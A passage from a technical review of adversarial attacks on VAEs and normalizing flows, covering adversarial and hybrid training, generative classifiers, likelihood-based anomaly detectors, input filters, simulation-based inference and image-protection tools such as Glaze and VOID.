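At each step of adversarial training, PGD searches for the perturbation that raises an image's NLL most, and a weight update then lowers the NLL of the perturbed image. The flow therefore learns the distribution of attacked images instead of the data distribution.

### What training does to a Gaussian

Suppose the data have n dimensions and follow a spherical Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model is also a spherical Gaussian, and the attacker can move each point by a distance ε.

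1. The best attack moves each point directly away from μ, so a point at distance r ends up at distance r + ε.
2. These moves cancel on average, so the attacked data still have mean μ.
3. The average squared distance from μ rises from nσ² to nσ² + 2εE[r] + ε².
4. Refitting the Gaussian to the attacked data sets its variance to this total divided by n.

The new variance is (1 + α)σ², where

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{n}\left[\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)^2+2\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\frac{\Gamma\left(\frac{n+1}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{n}{2}\right)}\right].$$

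The gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to fractions, comes from the average distance E[r].

In Pope and colleagues' theorem, every further step multiplies the variance by 1 + α again. After m steps, an attack on the original data raises the NLL by

$$\frac{n\alpha}{2(1+\alpha)^m},$$

and the NLL of clean data is higher than before training by

$$\frac{n}{2}\left[\frac{1}{(1+\alpha)^m}-1+m\log(1+\alpha)\right].$$

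More steps reduce the damage from an attack but increase the loss on clean data. With 10 dimensions, σ = 1 and ε = 1, α is about 0.72. One step reduces the damage from 3.58 to 2.09 nats and loses 0.61 nats on clean data. After two steps, the damage is 1.22 nats and the loss on clean data is 2.10 nats.

### Why the variance should stop growing

The paper's formula for α appears to leave out a factor of σ. This makes no difference in the example, where σ = 1. But with σ = 2, the correct α is 0.33, and a formula without σ would still give 0.72.

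The theorem also keeps α constant, although a perturbation of fixed size matters less as the variance grows. If we draw new data from the model after the first step and attack that data, the second α is only 0.53. After two steps, the attack does 1.37 nats of damage, and the model is 1.73 nats worse on clean data.

Real adversarial training instead attacks the original training data in every round. The best attack on a spherical Gaussian centred at μ doesn't depend on its variance, so the attacked data always have variance (1 + α)σ², and the model stops changing after one step.

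The table adds the increase in clean-data NLL from adversarial training to the damage from the attack. The sum is the NLL of attacked data after training, relative to the NLL of clean data before training. The row for hybrid training, which uses equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, follows from the same formulas.

| Training | Variance | Clean cost (nats) | Damage from attack (nats) | Sum |
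|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Hybrid | 1.36 | 0.21 | 2.64 | 2.85 |
| One step | 1.72 | 0.61 | 2.09 | 2.70 |
| Two steps, α recomputed | 2.63 | 1.73 | 1.37 | 3.10 |
| Two steps, α constant | 2.95 | 2.10 | 1.22 | 3.32 |

The sum is lowest after one step. Further widening makes the model less sensitive, but it gives even the attacked data a lower likelihood.

A smaller rise in NLL also doesn't make this Gaussian better at detecting anomalies. Its NLL depends only on the distance from μ before and after training, so both versions rank all points in the same order. If a detector flags the same share of clean data with either version, an attacker needs the same perturbation to get past it.

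When the variances are unequal, training does change the ranking. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with variances of 1 and 0.01, a perturbation of 0.3 mostly moves points along the narrow axis. One step would raise the smaller variance to about 0.15 and hardly change the larger one. The model is then more robust to the attack but less sensitive to real anomalies that differ from the data along the narrow axis.

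### One perturbation for every input

The same training fails against a universal perturbation, a single δ that the attacker adds to every input. Adding a constant to all the data shifts their mean but leaves their variance unchanged. Refitting the model therefore moves its centre to μ + δ without widening it, and a new perturbation of the same size does as much damage to data around the new centre as δ did to data around μ.

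The result is even worse on the original data. In the 10-dimensional example, a universal perturbation δ of length 1 raises the untrained model's average NLL by 0.5 nats. After training on δ, the model's centre is 1 away from the data, which raises the average NLL by 0.5 nats even without an attack. An attacker who switches to −δ doubles that distance, and the increase becomes 2 nats.

Training on perturbations in many different directions would avoid this shift. But perturbations of length 1 spread over 10 dimensions increase the variance in each dimension only from 1 to 1.1, which reduces the damage from a universal perturbation from 0.5 to 0.45 nats.

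### Results on deep flows

Pope and colleagues trained Glow with perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel value, which PGD found in 10 steps. The results on CIFAR-10, in bits per dimension, were:

| Training | Clean images | Attacked, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.4 | 2.0 million |
| Adversarial | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Hybrid | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Both methods removed the extreme scores. Attacked images also score below 7.5, the limit derived earlier for a simple model that adds random noise to a normal flow's images. Purely adversarial training made clean images much less probable under the model, as expected when it is trained only on attacked ones.

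Hybrid training avoided most of that increase in the clean score and was almost as robust. It does better here than in the Gaussian example because a Gaussian has to cover clean and attacked data with a single variance, while a deep flow can in principle learn them as two separate groups. An ideal mixture of the two would add at most one bit per clean image. The actual increase of 0.2 bits per dimension is about 600 bits per image, so the trained Glow is far from this ideal. On LSUN Bedroom, hybrid training raised the clean score more, from 2.4 to 2.9.

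The final tests used 32 PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on LSUN, more than the attacks used in training. This is some evidence that the models learned to resist more than just short attacks. But the tests used the same method and loss as in training, and a differently designed attack might do more damage.

Pope and colleagues also do not report any attack that lowers the NLL of anomalous images on the adversarially trained models. Adversarial training could make this attack easier, because it trains the flow to assign lower NLL to images with unnatural pixel patterns. On a normally trained Glow, an attacked noise image had an NLL of 4.2. If the hybrid model gave that image a similar NLL, the model would still rank it as more probable than an attacked photograph with an NLL of 5.9.

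### Adversarial training for compression

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Scale Architectures Matter*, repeated both kinds of training on an integer discrete flow (IDF), which maps whole-number pixel values to whole-number codes. An IDF can compress images without loss. Images with a higher likelihood need fewer bits, so an attack that raises the NLL makes the file larger. The compression ratio is 8 divided by the NLL in bits per dimension, so a ratio of 1 means no compression.

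Their own defence, the R-IDF, penalises large weights and steep slopes in one layer of the flow, without using attacked images. Like many flows, the IDF has a multi-scale architecture, in which some layers set aside part of the code early and a network predicts the distribution of that part from the rest. Xia and colleagues argue that these layers are the weak point, especially the one nearest the input, which handles the most dimensions. Removing the multi-scale architecture from Glow or a continuous version of the IDF adds about 1 bit per dimension, so they keep it and apply the penalties to the first of these layers.

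The table gives compression ratios, where higher is better.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | SVHN, clean | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.41 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 3.79 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | 1.85 | 1.60 | 1.44 | 2.75 | 1.71 | 1.42 |
| Hybrid | 2.27 | 1.57 | 1.39 | 3.19 | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| R-IDF | 2.38 | 1.40 | 1.32 | 3.67 | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| R-IDF with hybrid | 2.27 | 1.63 | 1.44 | 3.18 | 1.73 | 1.38 |

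Hybrid training again recovered much of the clean performance while losing little robustness. The R-IDF compressed clean images best among the defended models, and one pass through the training data took 6.5 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for adversarial training. Xia and colleagues write that its robustness is not significantly lower than that of the adversarially trained model, but this understates the gap from ε = 2 upwards. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, the R-IDF uses about 5.7 bits per dimension and the adversarially trained model about 5.0.

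These tests used only 10 steps of PGD, the same number as in training, which seems to be too few. On SVHN, the normally trained model's ratio was 1.17 at ε = 2 but 1.20 at ε = 3, so the attack was weaker at the higher limit. A perfect attack could not get weaker as the limit rises, because every perturbation allowed at ε = 2 is also allowed at ε = 3.

A test of universal perturbations also suggests that the trained models may be less robust than the table indicates. Xia and colleagues attacked one randomly chosen image, added the resulting perturbation to the other test images, and repeated this 20 times. On SVHN at ε = 3, PGD perturbations reused in this way lowered the average ratio to 1.03, so they did more damage than PGD perturbations computed for each image separately.

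Xia and colleagues developed a stronger attack for multi-scale flows. At each step, it gives more weight to whichever part of the NLL has just grown fastest. At ε = 1 on CIFAR-10, it lowered the normal IDF's ratio to 1.24, compared with 1.39 for PGD. It did almost no better than PGD on the R-IDF, and they do not report testing it on the adversarially trained models.

### Does limiting the slope work instead?

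Xia and colleagues tested whether a Residual Flow, whose design limits its slope in both directions, also resists attacks on likelihood. They used CIFAR-10, again with 10-step PGD and without adversarial training. The scores are in bits per dimension.

| Flow | Clean | Random noise, ε = 3 | PGD, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 2 | PGD, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 3.39 | 5.11 | 6.6 | 14.12 | 25.31 |
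| RealNVP | 3.53 | 4.87 | 6.82 | 7.47 | 8.14 |
| Residual Flow | 3.12 | 4.99 | 5.62 | 7.02 | 8.12 |
| R-IDF | 3.36 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 5.71 | 5.92 |

The Residual Flow avoids Glow's rapid growth, but at ε = 3 it does no better than RealNVP, which has no such limit. The R-IDF does much better than both, with scores close to or below the simple noisy model's limits of 4.9, 5.7 and 6.2 at the three values of ε.

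The limit on a Residual Flow's slope is weak partly because it applies to each block separately. Each block adds a correction to its input, and the correction's slope must stay below a constant κ < 1. According to *Implicit Normalizing Flows* (2021), the slope of one block can therefore reach almost 2, and the slope of L blocks together can reach almost 2^L.

This makes it hard to derive a useful guarantee for the likelihood. *On the expressivity of bi-Lipschitz normalizing flows* (2021) bounds the slope of m blocks by (1 + κ)^m and the slope of their inverse by 1/(1 − κ)^m. With ten blocks and κ = 0.9, the volume term could lie anywhere between about −33 and +9 bits per dimension. These bounds therefore allow a perturbation to change it by up to 42 bits per dimension, while storing the image uncompressed takes only 8.

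Xia and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a perturbation can raise the NLL, but it contains unspecified constants and they never calculate its value. One of its terms appears to lack the square of the flow's Lipschitz constant, so the printed bound is too small for a steep flow. So no flow in these studies has a certified likelihood comparable to the certified margin that Barrett and colleagues derived for VAEs.

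A stricter slope limit would give a tighter bound, but the flow would fit the data less well. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019) describes this as a fundamental trade-off, in which greater numerical stability reduces the set of distributions a flow can represent accurately.

### Gradient penalties and noise

More recent work on robust flow training comes mostly from simulation-based inference, where scientists simulate data from known parameter values, then train a conditional flow to estimate the parameters behind a real observation. *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference* (Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke, 2023) showed that attacks making barely noticeable changes to the observation could drastically alter the estimated distribution of the parameters. The paper's defence improved robustness by penalising the Fisher information,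 which measures how sharply that distribution changes with the observation.

Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, start from a worst case similar to Pope and colleagues'. They look for the flow with the lowest loss under the worst data distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of the training data. Solving this exactly would require an inner search like PGD, so they replace the search with a gradient penalty:

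$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell(z_i)+\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i)\|^2\right)^{1/2},$$

where ℓ is the NLL of the correct parameters, z_i is a simulated observation together with its parameters, and N is the number of simulations.

With this penalty, the best variance for the 10-dimensional Gaussian becomes σ² + 2εσ/√n = 1.63, close to the 1.72 that adversarial training gives. The penalty also takes much less computation than PGD. Training with it took about 1.25 times as long as ordinary training on a GPU and twice as long on a CPU, not counting the search for a good ε. In one test, that search and the final retraining raised the total time from 93 to 1,521 seconds.

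Laplante and colleagues aim to prevent overconfidence when simulations are scarce, and test no attacks. On a predator-prey model, the loss on new data was lowest at ε = 0.14, and larger values made the estimates too cautious. For image flows, the penalty might miss the worst attacks because it depends only on the slope at the training points. That slope could not predict how suddenly the damage to Glow grew on CIFAR-10.

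Training with random noise is even simpler, but noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose. In the Gaussian example, adding noise with a typical length of 1 raises the variance to only 1.1 and reduces the damage from an attack of the same length from 3.58 to 3.26 nats. The noise would have to be about 2.7 times as long as the attack to match one step of adversarial training.

Training with noise can protect against gross errors in the data. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) trains an estimator on data in which some values come from a distribution with many extreme outliers. This made the estimator considerably more resistant to outliers in a simple test, estimating the mean of a Gaussian. The outliers were extreme values such as −100, not perturbations chosen by an optimiser.

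*Robust Normalizing Flow using Bernstein-type Polynomials* (Ramasinghe, Fernando and colleagues, 2021) likewise designs a flow to withstand random errors, such as those from measuring instruments. *InFlow* (Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2021) adds an attention mechanism to a flow and reports that the model reliably detects outliers, including adversarial images. Detecting an attacked image does not make its likelihood stable, and an attacker who knows about the detector may be able to avoid it, as Uesato and colleagues did with PixelCNN. A limited search found no study after 2022 that trained image flows on attacked images, and none that tested adversarially trained flows against attacks that make anomalies look probable.

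## What do these attacks do to systems built on VAEs and flows?

A VAE or flow is usually one part of a larger system, so the harm from a wrong latent code or likelihood depends on how the rest of the system uses it. The effect is most direct in classifiers that compare likelihoods, where an attack on the likelihood can change the label.

### Classification by likelihood

A generative classifier uses a separate model of the images for each class. To classify an image x, it computes the likelihood of x under each model and applies Bayes' rule:

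$$p(y|x)=\frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{\sum_c p(x|c)\,p(c)}.$$

If the classes are equally common, a generative classifier assigns an image to the class that gives it the highest likelihood. An ordinary classifier has to label even random noise, but a generative one can reject an image whose likelihood is low under every class. Researchers therefore hoped that, to fool it, an attacker would have to make the image resemble a real member of the wrong class.

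Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained ten VAEs, one for each digit. They used the encoders only in training, because an attacker could fool an encoder. At test time, their classifier tries 8,000 random codes in each VAE's decoder and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. A digit scores well if its decoder can reproduce the image from a code that is probable under the prior.

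This design gives each image its own robustness guarantee. Let d_y be the distance from the image to the nearest picture that the correct digit's decoder can draw, and d_c the same distance for a wrong digit. A perturbation of L2 norm ε can raise d_y by at most ε and lower d_c by at most ε. If we ignore the penalty for improbable codes, the label can't change from y to c as long as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{d_c-d_y}{2}.$$

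For example, if the distances are 3 and 7, every perturbation with a norm below 2 is harmless. The guarantee assumes that the search finds the nearest picture. Schott and colleagues say it comes very close in practice.

They attacked the classifier with many existing methods and two of their own. One moves the image step by step towards the best reconstruction under a wrong digit. The other adds random black and white pixels until the label changes, then restores as many of the original pixels as it can while the label stays wrong. They report state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST under the L2 and L-infinity norms and for attacks that change as few pixels as possible. Most of the successful attacks moved the image towards something a person might also read as the wrong digit. Under L-infinity, the ranking depends on how much each pixel is allowed to change. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially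 trained network does better at a limit of 0.3, while a version of the new classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white would do better at 0.35.

Results on photographs were much less encouraging. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) reports that Li, Bradshaw and Sharma had trouble training an accurate generative classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested robustness on a two-class version instead. Fetaya and colleagues used all ten classes and trained a version of Glow whose codes follow a different Gaussian for each class, so one flow gives each image ten likelihoods, one per class.

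Classifying well does little to improve such a flow's training objective. Knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to saves at most 3.3 of the more than 10,000 bits needed to encode it. Trained on likelihood alone, the flow classified 56.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Adding a classification loss raised this to 83.2%, but it also raised the negative log-likelihood from 3.47 to 3.54 bits per dimension.

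For the same reason, a wrong label barely changes the likelihood. A flow can give the correct class a probability of 99.999% when the image's log-likelihood is only about 14 nats higher under that class than under each of the others. (Fetaya and colleagues give the gap as about 6, which is its value in base-10 logarithms.) Log-likelihoods vary far more than this between photographs, so an image paired with the wrong label doesn't stand out.

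### Why a good fit guarantees nothing

Fetaya and colleagues also prove that even a nearly perfect generative classifier can be easy to attack. Their example uses a ball of radius 1 surrounded by a thin shell. Suppose the space has 3,072 dimensions and the shell is 0.01 thick. Class A lies almost entirely in the shell, with 0.1% of it in the ball. Class B lies almost entirely elsewhere, with 0.0001% of it in the ball. If the classes are equally common, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that a point in the ball belongs to A.

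Suppose the model is exact for B but spreads A evenly over the ball and the shell. In so many dimensions, the shell has about 19 trillion times the volume of the ball, so the model puts almost none of A in the ball and assigns points there to B with odds of about 19 million to 1. This mistake hardly affects the fit, because the KL divergence between the data and the model is only about 0.01 nats.

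An attacker can move almost any point of class A into the ball by shifting it at most 0.01. The model then labels it B and gives it a higher likelihood than before, so a detector that flags low likelihoods can't catch it.

The proof rules out a general guarantee based on how well the model fits the data, but it still allows guarantees that depend on the design of a particular classifier, such as the margin that Schott and colleagues derive.

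### Anomaly detection

A likelihood-based detector rejects any image whose negative log-likelihood exceeds a threshold. Fetaya and colleagues added one to their classifier, with thresholds of 1.4 bits per dimension on MNIST and 4.0 on CIFAR-10. It accepted every clean MNIST test image but rejected 21.4% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images.

They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which follows gradients to find a small perturbation that changes the label, and the boundary attack, which uses only the system's decisions. The boundary attack starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. In a second round, they adapted both attacks to the detector. They added a penalty to the Carlini-Wagner attack for exceeding the threshold, and they restricted the boundary attack to starting from a real image of another class and avoiding rejection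 on the way.

The table shows how often an attack on the flow with the added classification loss changed the label and passed the detector. The perturbation's L2 norm could be up to 1.5 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and attack | Attack on the classifier only | Attack on classifier and detector |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 17% |
| MNIST, boundary | 43% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 6% |
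| CIFAR-10, boundary | 67% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector gave no protection against the adapted boundary attack, even though it rejected a fifth of the clean photographs. The perturbations were also tiny. A norm of 0.13, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 0.6 of a brightness level. If Fetaya and colleagues had tested only the Carlini-Wagner attack, the detector would have looked effective.

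The table supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the flow is robust on MNIST. The adapted boundary attack failed completely, but the simpler version evaded the detector 43% of the time even though it wasn't designed to, so a real attacker would use the simpler version.

To explain the difference between the datasets, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes. On MNIST, the blends were less probable than real digits, and the detector accepted all the blends for only 0.5% of the 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, it did so for all 1,179 pairs, and the blends were on average slightly more probable than the photographs. Blending two photographs smooths out detail, so the CIFAR-10 result fits the earlier finding that flows assign higher probability to images with low variance and predictable pixels. The result also means that the boundary attack can move from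 one class to another through blends that the detector accepts.

The problem comes from modelling complex images, even ones that are easy to classify. When Fetaya and colleagues put CIFAR-10 photographs behind the MNIST digits, the flow still classified 98% of the images correctly, but it again assigned blends of these images as high a probability as real ones.

These tests cover images altered to fool a classifier, whereas a medical or industrial detector is meant to flag naturally unusual inputs. An attacker could make such a detector reject normal inputs or accept abnormal ones. Causing false alarms looks easy with an ordinary flow, since changes of one brightness level were enough to raise the average NLL of Pope and colleagues' Glow on CIFAR-10 well above a threshold like 4.0.

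Other detectors measure how accurately a VAE reproduces its input and reject inputs with a large error. For false alarms, the attacker can use a maximum-damage attack. To hide an anomaly, the attacker minimises

$$\|x+\delta-g(\mu(x+\delta))\|_2$$

over small perturbations δ, so that the VAE reproduces the altered anomaly well. Attacks on detectors of AI-generated images already exploit this kind of score. A limited search found no test of either attack on a VAE that screens for natural anomalies, such as abnormal scans, but it may have missed some.

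### Filters in front of a classifier

A system can try to repair suspicious inputs instead of rejecting them. It passes each input through a VAE and gives the reconstruction to a classifier. The VAE learned to produce normal data, so it should remove the perturbation.

Schott and colleagues explain why filtering inputs this way often fails. Many adversarial images still look like normal data, so the filter tends to leave them mostly unchanged. The classifier behind the filter is also as vulnerable as before, so an attacker only needs an input whose reconstruction the classifier gets wrong.

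An attacker who knows about the filter can easily find that input, because the VAE and the classifier together form one differentiable function and PGD can follow its gradient. An attacker who knows only the classifier follows a different gradient, and the filter may remove the resulting perturbation. A test with this weaker attacker therefore measures how well the filter removes perturbations designed for the classifier alone.

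Ghosh, Losalka and Black used a VAE with a Gaussian mixture prior both to classify images and to detect attacks. But Fetaya and colleagues point out that the model was tested only on simple datasets and with the single-step fast gradient sign method.

*Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders* (Khan, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) simulates a mobile base station that must choose one of 128 narrow radio beams for each phone. A classifier uses 13 measurements of signal strength to choose the beam, and it picks the best one about 86% of the time. An attacker who disturbs the measurements can send the beam in the wrong direction.

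Khan and colleagues trained a small VAE on pairs of attacked and clean measurements to output the clean version of either. With this VAE as a filter, accuracy stayed at about 85% when the perturbation had 32% of the signal's power. Without a defence, a perturbation as strong as the signal lowered accuracy by more than 80%.

It is surprising that the filter can undo such a large change, but the way the perturbation is made may partly explain it. The attacker takes a single step along the classifier's gradient, and the filter was trained on perturbations made the same way, so it may have learned to detect and subtract that particular pattern. The gradient also depends on which beam is correct, so the perturbation may reveal some information about the right answer.

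Khan and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. They also define a stronger attacker who knows the VAE, but the attacks they describe use gradients from the classifier or a substitute for it, without the filter. The 85% figure is therefore evidence of how the defence performs against an attacker who doesn't know about the filter or ignores it.

An attack aimed at the generative model can do much more damage, as Willetts and colleagues found for classifiers that used an ordinary VAE's reconstructions. *VOID* studies two filters that use latent diffusion models, which contain a VAE, to clean images before they reach an ImageNet classifier. It reports that the classifier loses almost all its accuracy when the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 4 levels.

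| Filter | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | VOID's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCP | 77.6% | 73.9% | 74.2% | 0.1% |
| DBLP | 78.0% | 75.6% | 74.8% | 0.1% |

AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks on classifiers. Both filters seemed almost immune to it, but they failed against an attack that targets the generative model inside each filter. That attack disrupts the diffusion process as well as the VAE's encoder, so the table doesn't show how much damage came from the encoder alone.

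### Inference from simulations

Scientists who use conditional flows for simulation-based inference face a similar risk. They train the flow once and then apply it to every new observation (amortised inference). If someone alters an observation, the scientists get whatever distribution the flow outputs for it, as they would with a VAE's encoder.

Gloeckler and colleagues showed that attackers can exploit this, and an approximation for small perturbations explains why their penalty on the Fisher information F helps:

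$$\mathrm{KL}\left(q(\theta|x)\,\|\,q(\theta|x+\delta)\right)\approx\frac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}F(x)\,\delta ,$$

where q is the flow's estimate, θ the parameters, x the observation and δ the perturbation. Suppose the estimate is a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, whose mean moves as far as the observation does. Shifting the observation by 0.3 then changes the estimate by 4.5 nats. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the change would be only 1.1 nats.

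But if 0.1 was the correct standard deviation, the wider estimate is twice as uncertain as it should be. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) describes the Fisher penalty as trading some accuracy for robustness. It proposes a different training loss that uses unlabelled data and, it argues, avoids this trade-off. However, it mainly addresses the mismatch between simulations and real data, rather than perturbations chosen by an optimiser. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* found the same kind of trade-off for outliers, with more robust estimators using clean data less efficiently.

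Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, offer a guarantee, but only against outliers. They train a flow to model the data for given parameters, then combine many observations into one estimate. The usual method adds up the log-likelihoods, and they prove that this lets a single extreme value pull the estimate arbitrarily far.

Their own method replaces the log-likelihood with a loss based on its slope with respect to the data, and gives less weight to observations far from the rest. The weight is

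$$w(x)=\left(1+d(x)^2\right)^{-1/\zeta},$$

where d(x) is the distance from a robust estimate of the data's centre, measured in units of their spread. With ζ = 1, the squared weight that enters the main terms of the loss is about 0.0001 for an observation 10 units away. For the type of flow they use, a masked autoregressive flow, the proof requires ζ to be at most 1, although earlier work usually set it to 2.

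Bharti and colleagues prove that a very small fraction of corrupted observations can have only a bounded effect on the estimate, however extreme their values. For a faster version that uses a simpler model instead of the flow, they also prove that replacing one observation with any other value changes the estimate by a bounded KL divergence. They don't show how small either bound is.

They tested both robust versions on 100 observations, with about a tenth of them shifted by −50. Over 20 runs, the 95% region of the usual method never contained the true parameters, while those of both robust versions always did. The mean squared error fell from 15.0 with the usual method to 5.5 with the flow and 6.1 with the simpler model. A competing method without a guarantee had an even lower error of 3.8, but its region never contained the true parameters, so it was badly overconfident.

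This guarantee does not cover the attack that Gloeckler and colleagues studied. If an attacker moves every observation by 0.1 units, none of them is an outlier. An observation 0.1 units from the centre has a squared weight of 0.98, so the method gives the altered data almost full weight. Bharti and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover other problems, such as a shift in the whole distribution.

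### Image compression

A learned codec for lossy compression works much like a VAE. The encoder turns an image into a code, the codec rounds the code and stores it in as few bits as possible, and the decoder rebuilds the image. Training minimises the number of bits plus a weighted reconstruction error, so an attacker can try to increase either one. Extra bits waste storage or bandwidth, while a larger error can make the receiver see a damaged or different picture, as in Kos and colleagues' kitten example.

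Xia and colleagues' attacks on a flow-based codec made the compressed files larger, and without a defence they removed almost all the benefit of compression. The codec is lossless, so the decoded image still matched the input exactly. The result may not apply to lossy codecs, because rounding and discarding detail may remove some perturbations.

### The autoencoders inside image generators

Artists can use these attacks to try to protect their pictures from imitation with image generators. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion use a VAE to encode a picture before editing it or learning its style. An artist can add a faint perturbation to a picture before publishing it, so that the VAE encodes it poorly when someone tries to imitate it.

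Glaze and Nightshade, two tools for this purpose, use a form of latent attack that moves an image's code towards that of a decoy image. But *VOID* reports that existing protections of this general kind leave the code fairly close to the original, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.65, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

The paper attributes this to the encoder's mean. It reports that, across five VAEs from the Stable Diffusion family, the average slope of the response to changes in the image was 0.78 for the mean and 6.46 for the standard deviation. These figures are probably estimates, because networks this large are hard to bound exactly, and optimising the perturbation might reveal steeper directions. They still suggest a different weak point from the one Camuto and colleagues found in small VAEs, where most of the damage came through the mean.

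VOID therefore attacks the standard deviation. Its loss for the encoder is simply the sum of the standard deviations,

$$L=\sum_i \sigma_i(x+\delta),$$

which PGD maximises while changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels. Since the code is μ + σ ⊙ ε, a large σ buries the picture's content in random noise. The similarity to the original code falls to about zero.

The full method also disrupts the diffusion process, but the encoder attack causes most of the damage. The paper measures damage by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is higher when the features of two sets of images differ more. The encoder loss alone gave an average FID of 366, compared with 344 for the full method. The other parts of the method mainly make the perturbation less visible and help it work on other models. In the main comparison, the full method scored 365, the best earlier protection 113, and random noise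 of the same size 14.

Someone who wants to imitate the picture can try to remove the protection. For one common editing method, VOID's FID fell from 299 to 201 after JPEG compression and to 162 after smoothing. DiffShortcut, the most effective published countermeasure in the test, lowered it to 113, close to the 121 that Smooth, a strong earlier protection, achieved against the same editing method with no countermeasure. VOID's perturbations still have an effect after these countermeasures, but they lose much of their advantage.

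A simpler countermeasure would be to set the noise to zero and use the mean as the code. This would remove the direct effect of a large standard deviation, though the perturbation may also have changed the mean. The paper's main tests of countermeasures don't include this one.

Protection also weakens when the imitator uses a different model. The paper computed its perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested them on two newer generators, FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 Klein. The FID was 105 on FLUX.1 Kontext and 87 on FLUX.2 Klein, and the edited pictures had distorted content and wrong colours instead of turning into pure noise. An artist can't know which autoencoder a future imitator will use, and can't change the perturbation in copies that other people have already downloaded.
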